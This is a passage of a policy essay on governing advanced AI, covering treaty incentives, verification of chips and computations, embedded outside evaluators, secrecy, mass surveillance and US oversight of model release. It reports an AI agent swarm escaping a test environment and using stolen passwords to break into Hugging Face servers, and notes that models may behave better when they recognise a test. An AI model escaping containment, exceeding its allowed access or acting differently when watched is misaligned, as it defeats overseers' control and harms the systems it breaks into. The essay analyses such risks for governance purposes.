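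Trade pressure was not enough to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. They joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for replacing CFCs. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply, and companies were already working on substitutes.

AI proposals copy parts of this design. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose that an international body certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and would not export specialised hardware to those countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would reserve the most advanced chips for participants.

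Like Amodei's offer of coalition membership, these incentives would probably work better on a country that wants data centres than on China. If a government values staying outside at 100 and would lose only 40 if all the affected trade were cut off, it will stay outside even when every other country has joined. Making refrigerators with CFCs, by contrast, offers a government little military advantage. China might also doubt that members would cut off trade with such a large economy, because doing so would hurt them too.

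### Starting with everybody

A different approach is to include every country from the start and ask very little of them. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester proposed this in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006) for nanotechnology in general, including ordinary materials already close to market. Their treaty would set out common aims, create institutions and require countries to share information. As members learned more about the risks, they would add binding rules in separate agreements called protocols.

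The Montreal Protocol grew out of such a treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, in only two years. Climate change shows how slow the method can be. The UN's framework convention of 1992 contained no binding emissions cuts. The Kyoto Protocol added some five years later, but only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it.

Abbott and colleagues accept that a framework has little effect on behaviour at first. A country can join and carry on as before. That may be tolerable while scientists are still unsure whether a danger exists, but it is a serious weakness when a dangerous capability may be a year or two away. Brent Blackwelder, who responded to their proposal, wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology before any negotiations. A moratorium would deal with the delay, but it would need the agreement between governments that a framework is supposed to build.

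*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, applies the framework approach to AI. A framework could complement a faster coalition or pact by giving other countries a place to negotiate and a ready procedure for adding rules.

Martine Rothblatt, an American satellite entrepreneur, wanted to use profits to attract countries. She proposed IntelRep, a treaty organisation for molecular manufacturing modelled on Intelsat, which ran communications satellites for its member countries. Every country that signed would get a small share and could buy more. Rothblatt thought the United States might buy 20–30%. IntelRep would run competing laboratories in three regions (Asia, the Americas, and Europe with Africa), inspect work around the world, and sell products made with self-copying machines. Members would enforce its rules at home.

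Rothblatt expected almost every country to join IntelRep once the United States, Britain and China had. Intelsat's growth from 11 countries in 1964 to more than 140 partly supports that optimism, but the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik did no great harm, but a rival to IntelRep that made self-copying machines could restart the race IntelRep was supposed to prevent. IntelRep would also have a conflict of interest, because it would earn money by spreading the technology it inspected.

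### Does agreement need a crisis?

Many of these regimes followed a shock, as both supplier groups did. In a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on governing AI may also have to wait for a crisis. Until then, they expect the United States and China to put national advantage first, and smaller countries to care more about getting AI than restricting it.

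Their cases suggest that a crisis helps only under certain conditions. The financial crash of 2008 hurt all the major economies at once, and experts understood how it spread. Governments could respond through existing central banks and the G20, a forum of large economies. They created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to a much smaller response. Malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised its own cyber defences, but no international body had the authority or a plan to respond.

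Existing institutions do not guarantee success either. The World Health Organization was more than 70 years old when Covid-19 appeared, yet governments mostly responded separately. Its members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, when the United States was already leaving the organisation.

Even a successful response to a disaster may not restrict the technology. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims, but the treaties did not limit the kinds of reactor a country could build. An AI disaster could similarly lead to a better warning system while the race continued. A disaster that hurt one rival more than the other, or looked like an attack, could speed up the race.

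A catastrophe may also come before any smaller crisis that could force an agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a crisis has a 10% chance of happening each year and a catastrophe has a 2% chance. The smaller crisis then comes first with a probability of about 10 / (10 + 2), or 83%, and the catastrophe comes first in roughly one case in six. Governments can sometimes act earlier, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

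*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that governments should begin building an international AI agency now. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare, by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, setting up private channels between rivals and developing ways to shut down dangerous models. In the 30-year example, the total risk falls by about 1.4 percentage points for each year sooner the federation is founded, so having a treaty ready to sign could be worth a lot.

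But the drafts might leave out the hardest parts. Chatham House suggests negotiators could postpone questions of enforcement, cost and limits on sovereignty until states come to approve the treaty. Enforcement and sovereignty divided the Americans and the Soviets in 1946. A government might accept more in an emergency, but it would have to settle those questions in days or weeks.

Britain could start sooner through its presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but says it will need the support of both powers.

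## How much must states and companies reveal?

Whichever arrangement states choose, each party needs a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. That usually means opening factories, laboratories or data centres to inspectors who may work for a rival. An inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that would help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states sign so few agreements to limit weapons.

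In one model, a state that could arm in secret bargains with a rival that wants to check that it hasn't. The rival needs a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter the state from it. But the rival may also use what inspectors learn to attack the state, so the state needs to limit what they see. The two can agree only if some level of inspection is enough to deter cheating and still safe for the state to allow.

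The faster a state can build the weapon, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. Suppose that a year of secret work costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, that having the weapon is worth *G* more than getting caught, and that losing the agreement costs *S*. Ignoring a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if the yearly chance of detection, *d*, is high enough that

(*λ* + *d*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

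The left side is the expected loss, since the agreement ends if the weapon succeeds or if the rival detects the work. With invented values of 100 for *G*, 20 for *S* and 2 for *k*, inspections need a 33% chance of detecting the work if the weapon has a 10% chance of success each year, and an 88% chance if it has a 20% chance of success. A state that could safely allow inspections with a 50% chance of detection would sign in the first case but not in the second.

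Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections carried no security risk, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting the weapon was, because the state could show its rival everything.

### Ships, missiles and palaces

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did without inspectors because it limited battleships, which take years to build and are almost impossible to hide. Spies and newspapers could check compliance. The same powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but a factory that makes civilian aircraft can soon make bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance with those limits. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were. The head of its navy ministry worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

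American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The two countries agreed on limits in 1972, once satellites had made missile silos as easy to count as battleships.

The missiles covered by the 1987 treaty were smaller and travelled on trucks, so satellites could miss them. The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American plants, including those working on stealth technology. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. Inspectors watched the exit of one missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

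Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspection, concluding that their generals were resisting it mostly to hide waste and incompetence. How much secrecy a country needs is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and new leaders may judge differently.

States may also become more secretive. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. American satellites could still count Russian silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

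Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

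Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war. That is probably too confident, since many American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway. But the case shows why a neutral inspectorate may not be enough, even though in theory it could report only whether a state was complying. The inspected state also has to believe that its enemies have not infiltrated the inspectorate.

### The treaty without inspectors

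The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed germ weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no way to check. They learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

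Inspectors would have struggled to tell weapons work from civilian work, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a weapons laboratory can look like any other in satellite images. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features that make a technology hard to control: how closely its military uses resemble its civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the economy and the armed forces. Biology is hard to control on both counts, so inspectors would have to look closely, in places full of unrelated secrets.

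In 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years without Russia opening its main military laboratories. The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and still expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### Why ten inspections are not ten chances

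If one inspection has a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, ten independent inspections have a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Real inspections are not independent of one another. The same inspectors use the same intelligence and follow the same rules about where they may go, so whatever they miss on the first visit they may also miss on the next nine. The host also learns what the inspectors look for and can move equipment between visits.

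Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hidden site is somewhere inspectors may not enter or would never think to look. If it is anywhere else, each visit has a 40% chance of finding it. A single visit then has a 20% chance of success overall. Ten visits have about a 50% chance, and a hundred would do no better. An unrelated source with a 30% chance of exposing the site, such as a defector, would raise the total to about 65%. UN inspectors in Iraq benefited from such a source, discovering most of the country's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law fled over a family quarrel.

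### How would inspectors check AI?

A frontier AI model is a file that fits on a suitcase of disks, so inspectors would start with the chips needed to train it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the available methods in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. A "high" rating means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means the method still needs significant work, and "low" means it lacks even a working prototype.

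Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each one at the factory and track it to its buyer. Barnett and colleagues rate this approach high. Chips sold before registration began are harder to find, so in their draft agreement Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spying and surprise inspections. Chips that could securely report their own location would help, but that technology rates low.

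Inspectors would compare the chips in each data centre with the register, then leave cameras or stay on site. This also rates high. Gathering the chips into a few declared buildings rates medium.

A data centre could switch from running a chatbot to training a more dangerous model without any visible change to the building. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what inspectors might want to confirm about its computations: that the chips run only existing models, that a model in use has passed certain tests, or that training follows an agreed program and data.

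One method is recomputation. A device on the network cables records fingerprints of the data going in and out. Inspectors pick some of the work at random after it is done, and a computer that both sides trust repeats it. If the results do not match, the owner ran something else. If 1% of the work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. Random selection means these checks can be close to independent, unlike visits to suspected sites. But they only cover chips connected to the recorder, so they would miss a secret data centre.

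Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot of this system on a single rack of Nvidia chips, while a frontier data centre can have thousands of racks. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a small test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success. Barnett and colleagues gave low ratings to checks built into the chips and to checks that rely on software alone.

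**Protecting whistleblowers.** An engineer might know about a secret project that cameras can't detect. Hotlines and confidential interviews rate high because they need no new technology, but they face legal and political obstacles. California passed a law in 2025 to protect some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret state project could be prosecuted for spying.

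| Step | Ready in 2026 | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Following new chips from the factory | Finding every chip already sold; chips that securely report their location |
| Inspecting data centres | Visits, cameras and resident inspectors | Moving all large groups of chips to declared sites |
| Checking computations | Off-switches and limits on the links between chips | Proving at full scale what the chips ran |
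| Protecting whistleblowers | Hotlines and interviews | Protection from a government that wants to hide the project |

"Ready" means only that engineers know how to do it. Neither China nor the United States has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and perhaps military work. Under Amodo's proposal, which resembles the missile sensor of 1987, inspectors would confirm a few agreed facts without seeing the model, the training data or anything unrelated. If this works at full scale, the United States and China could check a great deal while revealing little. Until it does, resident inspectors would have to see more than either government is likely to want.

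States could also choose a limit that is easier to check. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which rivals could verify largely from outside because there are only dozens of highly advanced chip factories, all large and expensive. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid telling civilian ones from military ones, but that would have been far too disruptive. A moratorium on chips would be less disruptive, but it would also hold back medical research and everyday computing.

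### Outsiders with a desk

Inspectors who confirmed every chip and every training run could still miss how a company's newest model behaves. In July 2026, the swarm of OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei escaped from a test environment and used stolen passwords to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Outside experts had usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluations itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

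In September, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

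These terms are a clear improvement on the older arrangement that applied to a review published five days later. For that review, three METR researchers worked only from a report Anthropic had written about itself, and the company could have blocked publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the researchers did not change their conclusions.

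Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company does not publish everything. Some of the information could help criminals, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, could help competitors. Independent evaluators are supposed to see this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

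In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, and by its own account some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, with whom it shares a building. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but those officials have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The right to publish does not let METR stop anything a company does, but it gives METR some influence, since a company that threw its evaluators out would have to explain why.

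### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing information with an outside safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying misconduct, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

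OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was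 making their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, connects the three to the Hugging Face investigation and reports that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo about the case.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and someone can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons. But employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less, whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI could have reduced the damage by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an evaluator it has hired.

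On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

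Apollo's terms are meant to make any secrecy visible. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Employees' statements get less protection. Apollo can publish them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, although it may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A worried employee could therefore alert the assessors to a problem, but the public might never read the employee's own account.

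### The case for openness

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay from the early debate on nanotechnology, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy weakens the country that relies on it. Officials who work in secret escape criticism, so their mistakes last longer and corruption spreads more easily. An open society finds its errors sooner, so it should advance faster than a secretive rival.

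The science-fiction writer David Brin made a related argument about surveillance in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and asked who would be allowed to look through them. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where only the police can see the pictures and another where everyone can, so that citizens can watch the police as well. Brin preferred the second because people with power would also have to answer for what they did.

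Both arguments work well for mistakes that people can correct. METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, gave every other AI company a chance to look for the same weakness. The arguments work badly for a recipe that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone uses it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction and could not be deterred. At a rate of one in a million, if a million people could read and use a recipe for a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be about 63%. If only 100 people could, it would be about 0.01%, even without vetting them.

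Keeping dangerous research secret is hard. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining spread the idea. He had some success, but other scientists considered openness sacred or wanted the credit. When scientists later argued over whether to publish experiments on bird flu, the debate may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom adds that the record understates how often secrecy works, because nobody hears about the secrets that were kept. He considers censorship a stopgap at best, since other people can make the same discovery.

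Secrecy can be useful even if it is temporary. If it delays the release of a dangerous recipe by three years and a vaccine takes two years to develop, the vaccine will be ready first. There is a much stronger case for openness about how laboratories and companies behave, including their accidents, safety tests and broken promises. A laboratory can report that a virus escaped without publishing the virus's genome. In AI, the two kinds of information are harder to separate, because an explanation of how a company found a dangerous ability may also tell others how to create it. Plan A, which would make leading AI companies publish their algorithms, accepts that risk so that rivals can see what the others are doing.

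### Watching everyone

Checking states and companies would not stop one person from building a weapon at home. To prevent that, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI would analyse the recordings as they came in and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation needed them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use the system.

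Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. With 8.3 billion people, that comes to about $1.2 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not a forecast based on a design. He thinks the system might even save money, because preventing ordinary crime would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

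Errors are a bigger problem than cost. If one person in a million were dangerous, there would be about 8,300 such people worldwide. If the system spotted 99% of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8.3 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each real plotter it caught. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people per plotter, but this system would flag ten times as many. It would also miss 83 plotters, and if each could start a pandemic that killed billions, missing even one could be catastrophic.

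The software would also have to recognise when someone is preparing a crime. It could probably spot someone assembling a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. But a biologist making a weapon may do almost exactly what a biologist making a vaccine does, a problem treaty inspectors also face.

Bostrom himself lists the political dangers. A dictator could use the surveillance system to prevent any rebellion, an intolerant majority could hunt down unpopular opinions, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. The system would also do little to prevent war between states. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at controlling their own people, so better surveillance at home might make war worse.

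A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a newly published discovery could become dangerous within days, so waiting until the danger is clear might not work. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a police state that someone would only have to switch on. To make that harder, each use could require approval from several independent bodies, and officials could see only the information they needed. He also suggests showing anonymous clips to 100 random citizens and passing a clip to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it should be investigated.

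That would be a little closer to Brin's second city, but citizens still could not watch the officials. The safeguards would also have to survive the emergency the system was built for, when a frightened government would have the most reason to remove them. Bostrom thinks some risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to avoid the destruction of civilisation, and that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

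A government can gain some protection without monitoring everyone. Bostrom points out that some dangerous technologies might be difficult to use and need special equipment at first, possibly for several years. A government could then check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, track the most important materials and machines, and give staff a safe way to report a colleague. This would mean monitoring thousands of people at work rather than billions in their homes, and it might leave time to prepare a vaccine or another defence before amateurs could use the technology.

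## Who should decide, and who can check them?

Inspectors, licensing officials and treaty councils need somebody to set their rules and somebody to stop them if they go too far. There are two different arguments for involving the public. One is that democracies control dangerous technology better than other governments do, a claim that can be tested against history. The other is that people who bear a risk have a right to a say in it, even if a committee of experts would have chosen better without them.

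### Do open societies catch more dangers?

Hughes argues for democratic oversight on the basis of its results. He thinks the main threats come from secret military programmes and groups hiding in closed countries, and much less from publicly known research. In a democracy, trade unions and civic groups can look into a laboratory's work and raise the alarm, whereas people under an authoritarian government cannot organise even to complain about poisons or a suspicious pattern of illness. Democracies also tolerate fairly independent advisers, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science. Congress's decision to close that office in 1995 rather weakens the example.

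Soviet and Chinese history supports Hughes. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, no Soviet newspaper could challenge the official story that bad meat had caused the outbreak, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992. In 2003 Chinese officials understated the number of SARS cases in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the media and foreign reporters published his account.

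But democracies have kept similar secrets for just as long. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco, to see how a germ attack would spread. Residents did not find out for 26 years, twice as long as Russians waited for the truth about Sverdlovsk. In January 1947 six British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb without telling the rest of the cabinet. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial parts. American officials considered this defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, but some arms-control experts thought the bomb tests went too far. The *New York Times* revealed the projects in September 2001, six weeks after the United States had rejected the draft inspection protocol.

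Counting known secrets would not settle the matter, because open societies expose more of the secrets they keep. The cases do support a narrower version of Hughes's claim, that democracies are better at eventually discovering secret programmes and holding somebody to account, as the Senate did with its 1977 hearings on the germ tests. They seem much less good at preventing such programmes or exposing them quickly, which is a serious limitation if the interim period lasts only a few years.

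### A right to a say

The argument from rights doesn't depend on this record. A maxim from Roman law holds that what affects everyone should have everyone's approval. Ryan applies much the same idea to AI when he asks for institutions in which the people exposed to the dangers have helped write the rules. Likewise, a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when certain the operation is the best choice.

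But a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, while one country's voters may cause deaths abroad by allowing a risky experiment, or leave sick people there without a cure by forbidding it. Taken literally, the maxim would give nearly everyone alive a vote on every frontier model, yet still leave out people not yet born.

People could have a weaker, more practical right to know the rules, hear the reasons for a decision, and challenge it through a representative. Even this right rules out a fully secret system, however wise its officials are.

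### Why interim powers are hard to check

Interim decisions often have to be fast. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that took its newest models off the market, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by the non-profit legal group Protect Democracy. A legislature cannot debate such an order in that time, so it can only review the decision afterwards.

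The evidence is often secret, sometimes for good reasons. If a government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Another problem is that many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, and governments borrow those companies' staff and computers for testing.

An expiry date is a common safeguard, but American emergency law shows that it can easily fail when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents went on renewing it for more than 40 years.

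An expiry date works better when someone other than the holder of the power has to vote for renewal. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year Congress has a 10% chance of voting to end a permanent power and a 70% chance of voting to renew one that would otherwise lapse. The permanent power then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five years, and the temporary one has a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

The drawback of expiry dates is that Congress may let a useful law lapse. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress took six weeks to restore it. The government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, depends on the same law, which was due to expire again a year later. Expiry dates therefore suit powers to restrict people better than they suit laws that defences depend on.

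### A framework the public cannot read

The American framework for testing AI models before release has all of these problems. It is based on the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government reviews the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", who get it before the public does. The company and the government choose these partners together.

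The administration has not published the finished framework, so this account relies on Protect Democracy's summary of Axios's reporting. The framework covers closed models that could threaten national security, but not open ones. Officials from several parts of the administration review these models, so no single office is accountable for the review. During the review, even the developer's employees have restricted access to the model.

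In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. Conner works for the left-leaning Center for American Progress and also wrote its earlier criticism of the framework, so the two articles represent one opinion. However, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation has reached the same conclusion.

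Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text in August and sued four government offices on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies take part and what law authorises the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but the public learned very little from them, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government refused to release the main documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

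Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the withheld records as the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that argument. In August, however, an unnamed White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified and that the administration did not want to "broadcast" it. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the government classified the document later.

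The government has a reasonable case for hiding its tests and the names of its partners, since some of those names come from companies' confidential customer lists. The case for hiding the rules is much weaker, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from knowing who makes a decision, how long it takes or how a company can appeal. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but under the present rules outsiders would probably not know if it had.

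### Five safeguards

Judged by what outsiders know, the framework has none of five safeguards that would make such a power easier to check.

| Safeguard | What it would require | The American framework |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Congress defines the power and its limits | The order names no specific statute |
| Expiry date | The power lapses unless Congress renews it | None |
| Court review | A company can challenge a decision before a judge | The order creates no enforceable rights |
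| Independent inspectors | Outsiders check the government's tests and decisions | No known role for outsiders |
| Public reporting | The government publishes its rules and a summary of its decisions | The government has withheld the rules |

The lack of a statute matters more because companies don't seem free to refuse. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that OpenAI needed its permission. The order of 12 June did rest on a statute, the export-control law, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the law is a strained fit. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have created an export category for AI models, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025.

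A later president can revoke an executive order, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI. Revoking an order is quicker than waiting for a law to expire, but it leaves the decision to whoever holds the power. The James Madison Institute warns that a choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no clear standard. People who can show that a government action harmed them can still sue. The company Legion LegalTech sued over the June order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

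Court review matters especially when the government is already in a dispute with the company. Since early 2026 the Defense Department has been trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two have been fighting over it in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complains that the June order followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds, so nobody could tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Published criteria would also let honest officials show that they had applied the same standard to everyone.

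Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies in the September accord will hire their own outside auditors and have set a January date for reviews by their boards. But nobody outside the administration will check the government's decisions.

In the administration's defence, it had 60 days to write the framework, and outsiders know of no model it has permanently blocked. Congress could add most of the missing safeguards in one law. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, provided the law requires disclosure and lets both courts and Congress overturn the decision.

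### Is it regulatory capture?

Companies may shape a public law to suit themselves. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of this for over a year. In October 2025 he said it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the charge in August 2026, and he did so again after Amodei published his November plan. Because the accusation predates the plan, it needs to be checked against what the plan contains.

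Amodei replied in August that the rules he supports apply to Anthropic itself. They slow the leading developers but exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). This answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well. It is a weaker answer to concerns about a mid-sized challenger about to cross the threshold, or a close rival that a slowdown would keep in second place.

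Asking for regulation is also weak evidence of good faith. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from a market leader. But health groups also supported the law, and a law that helps the leading company can still be worth having.

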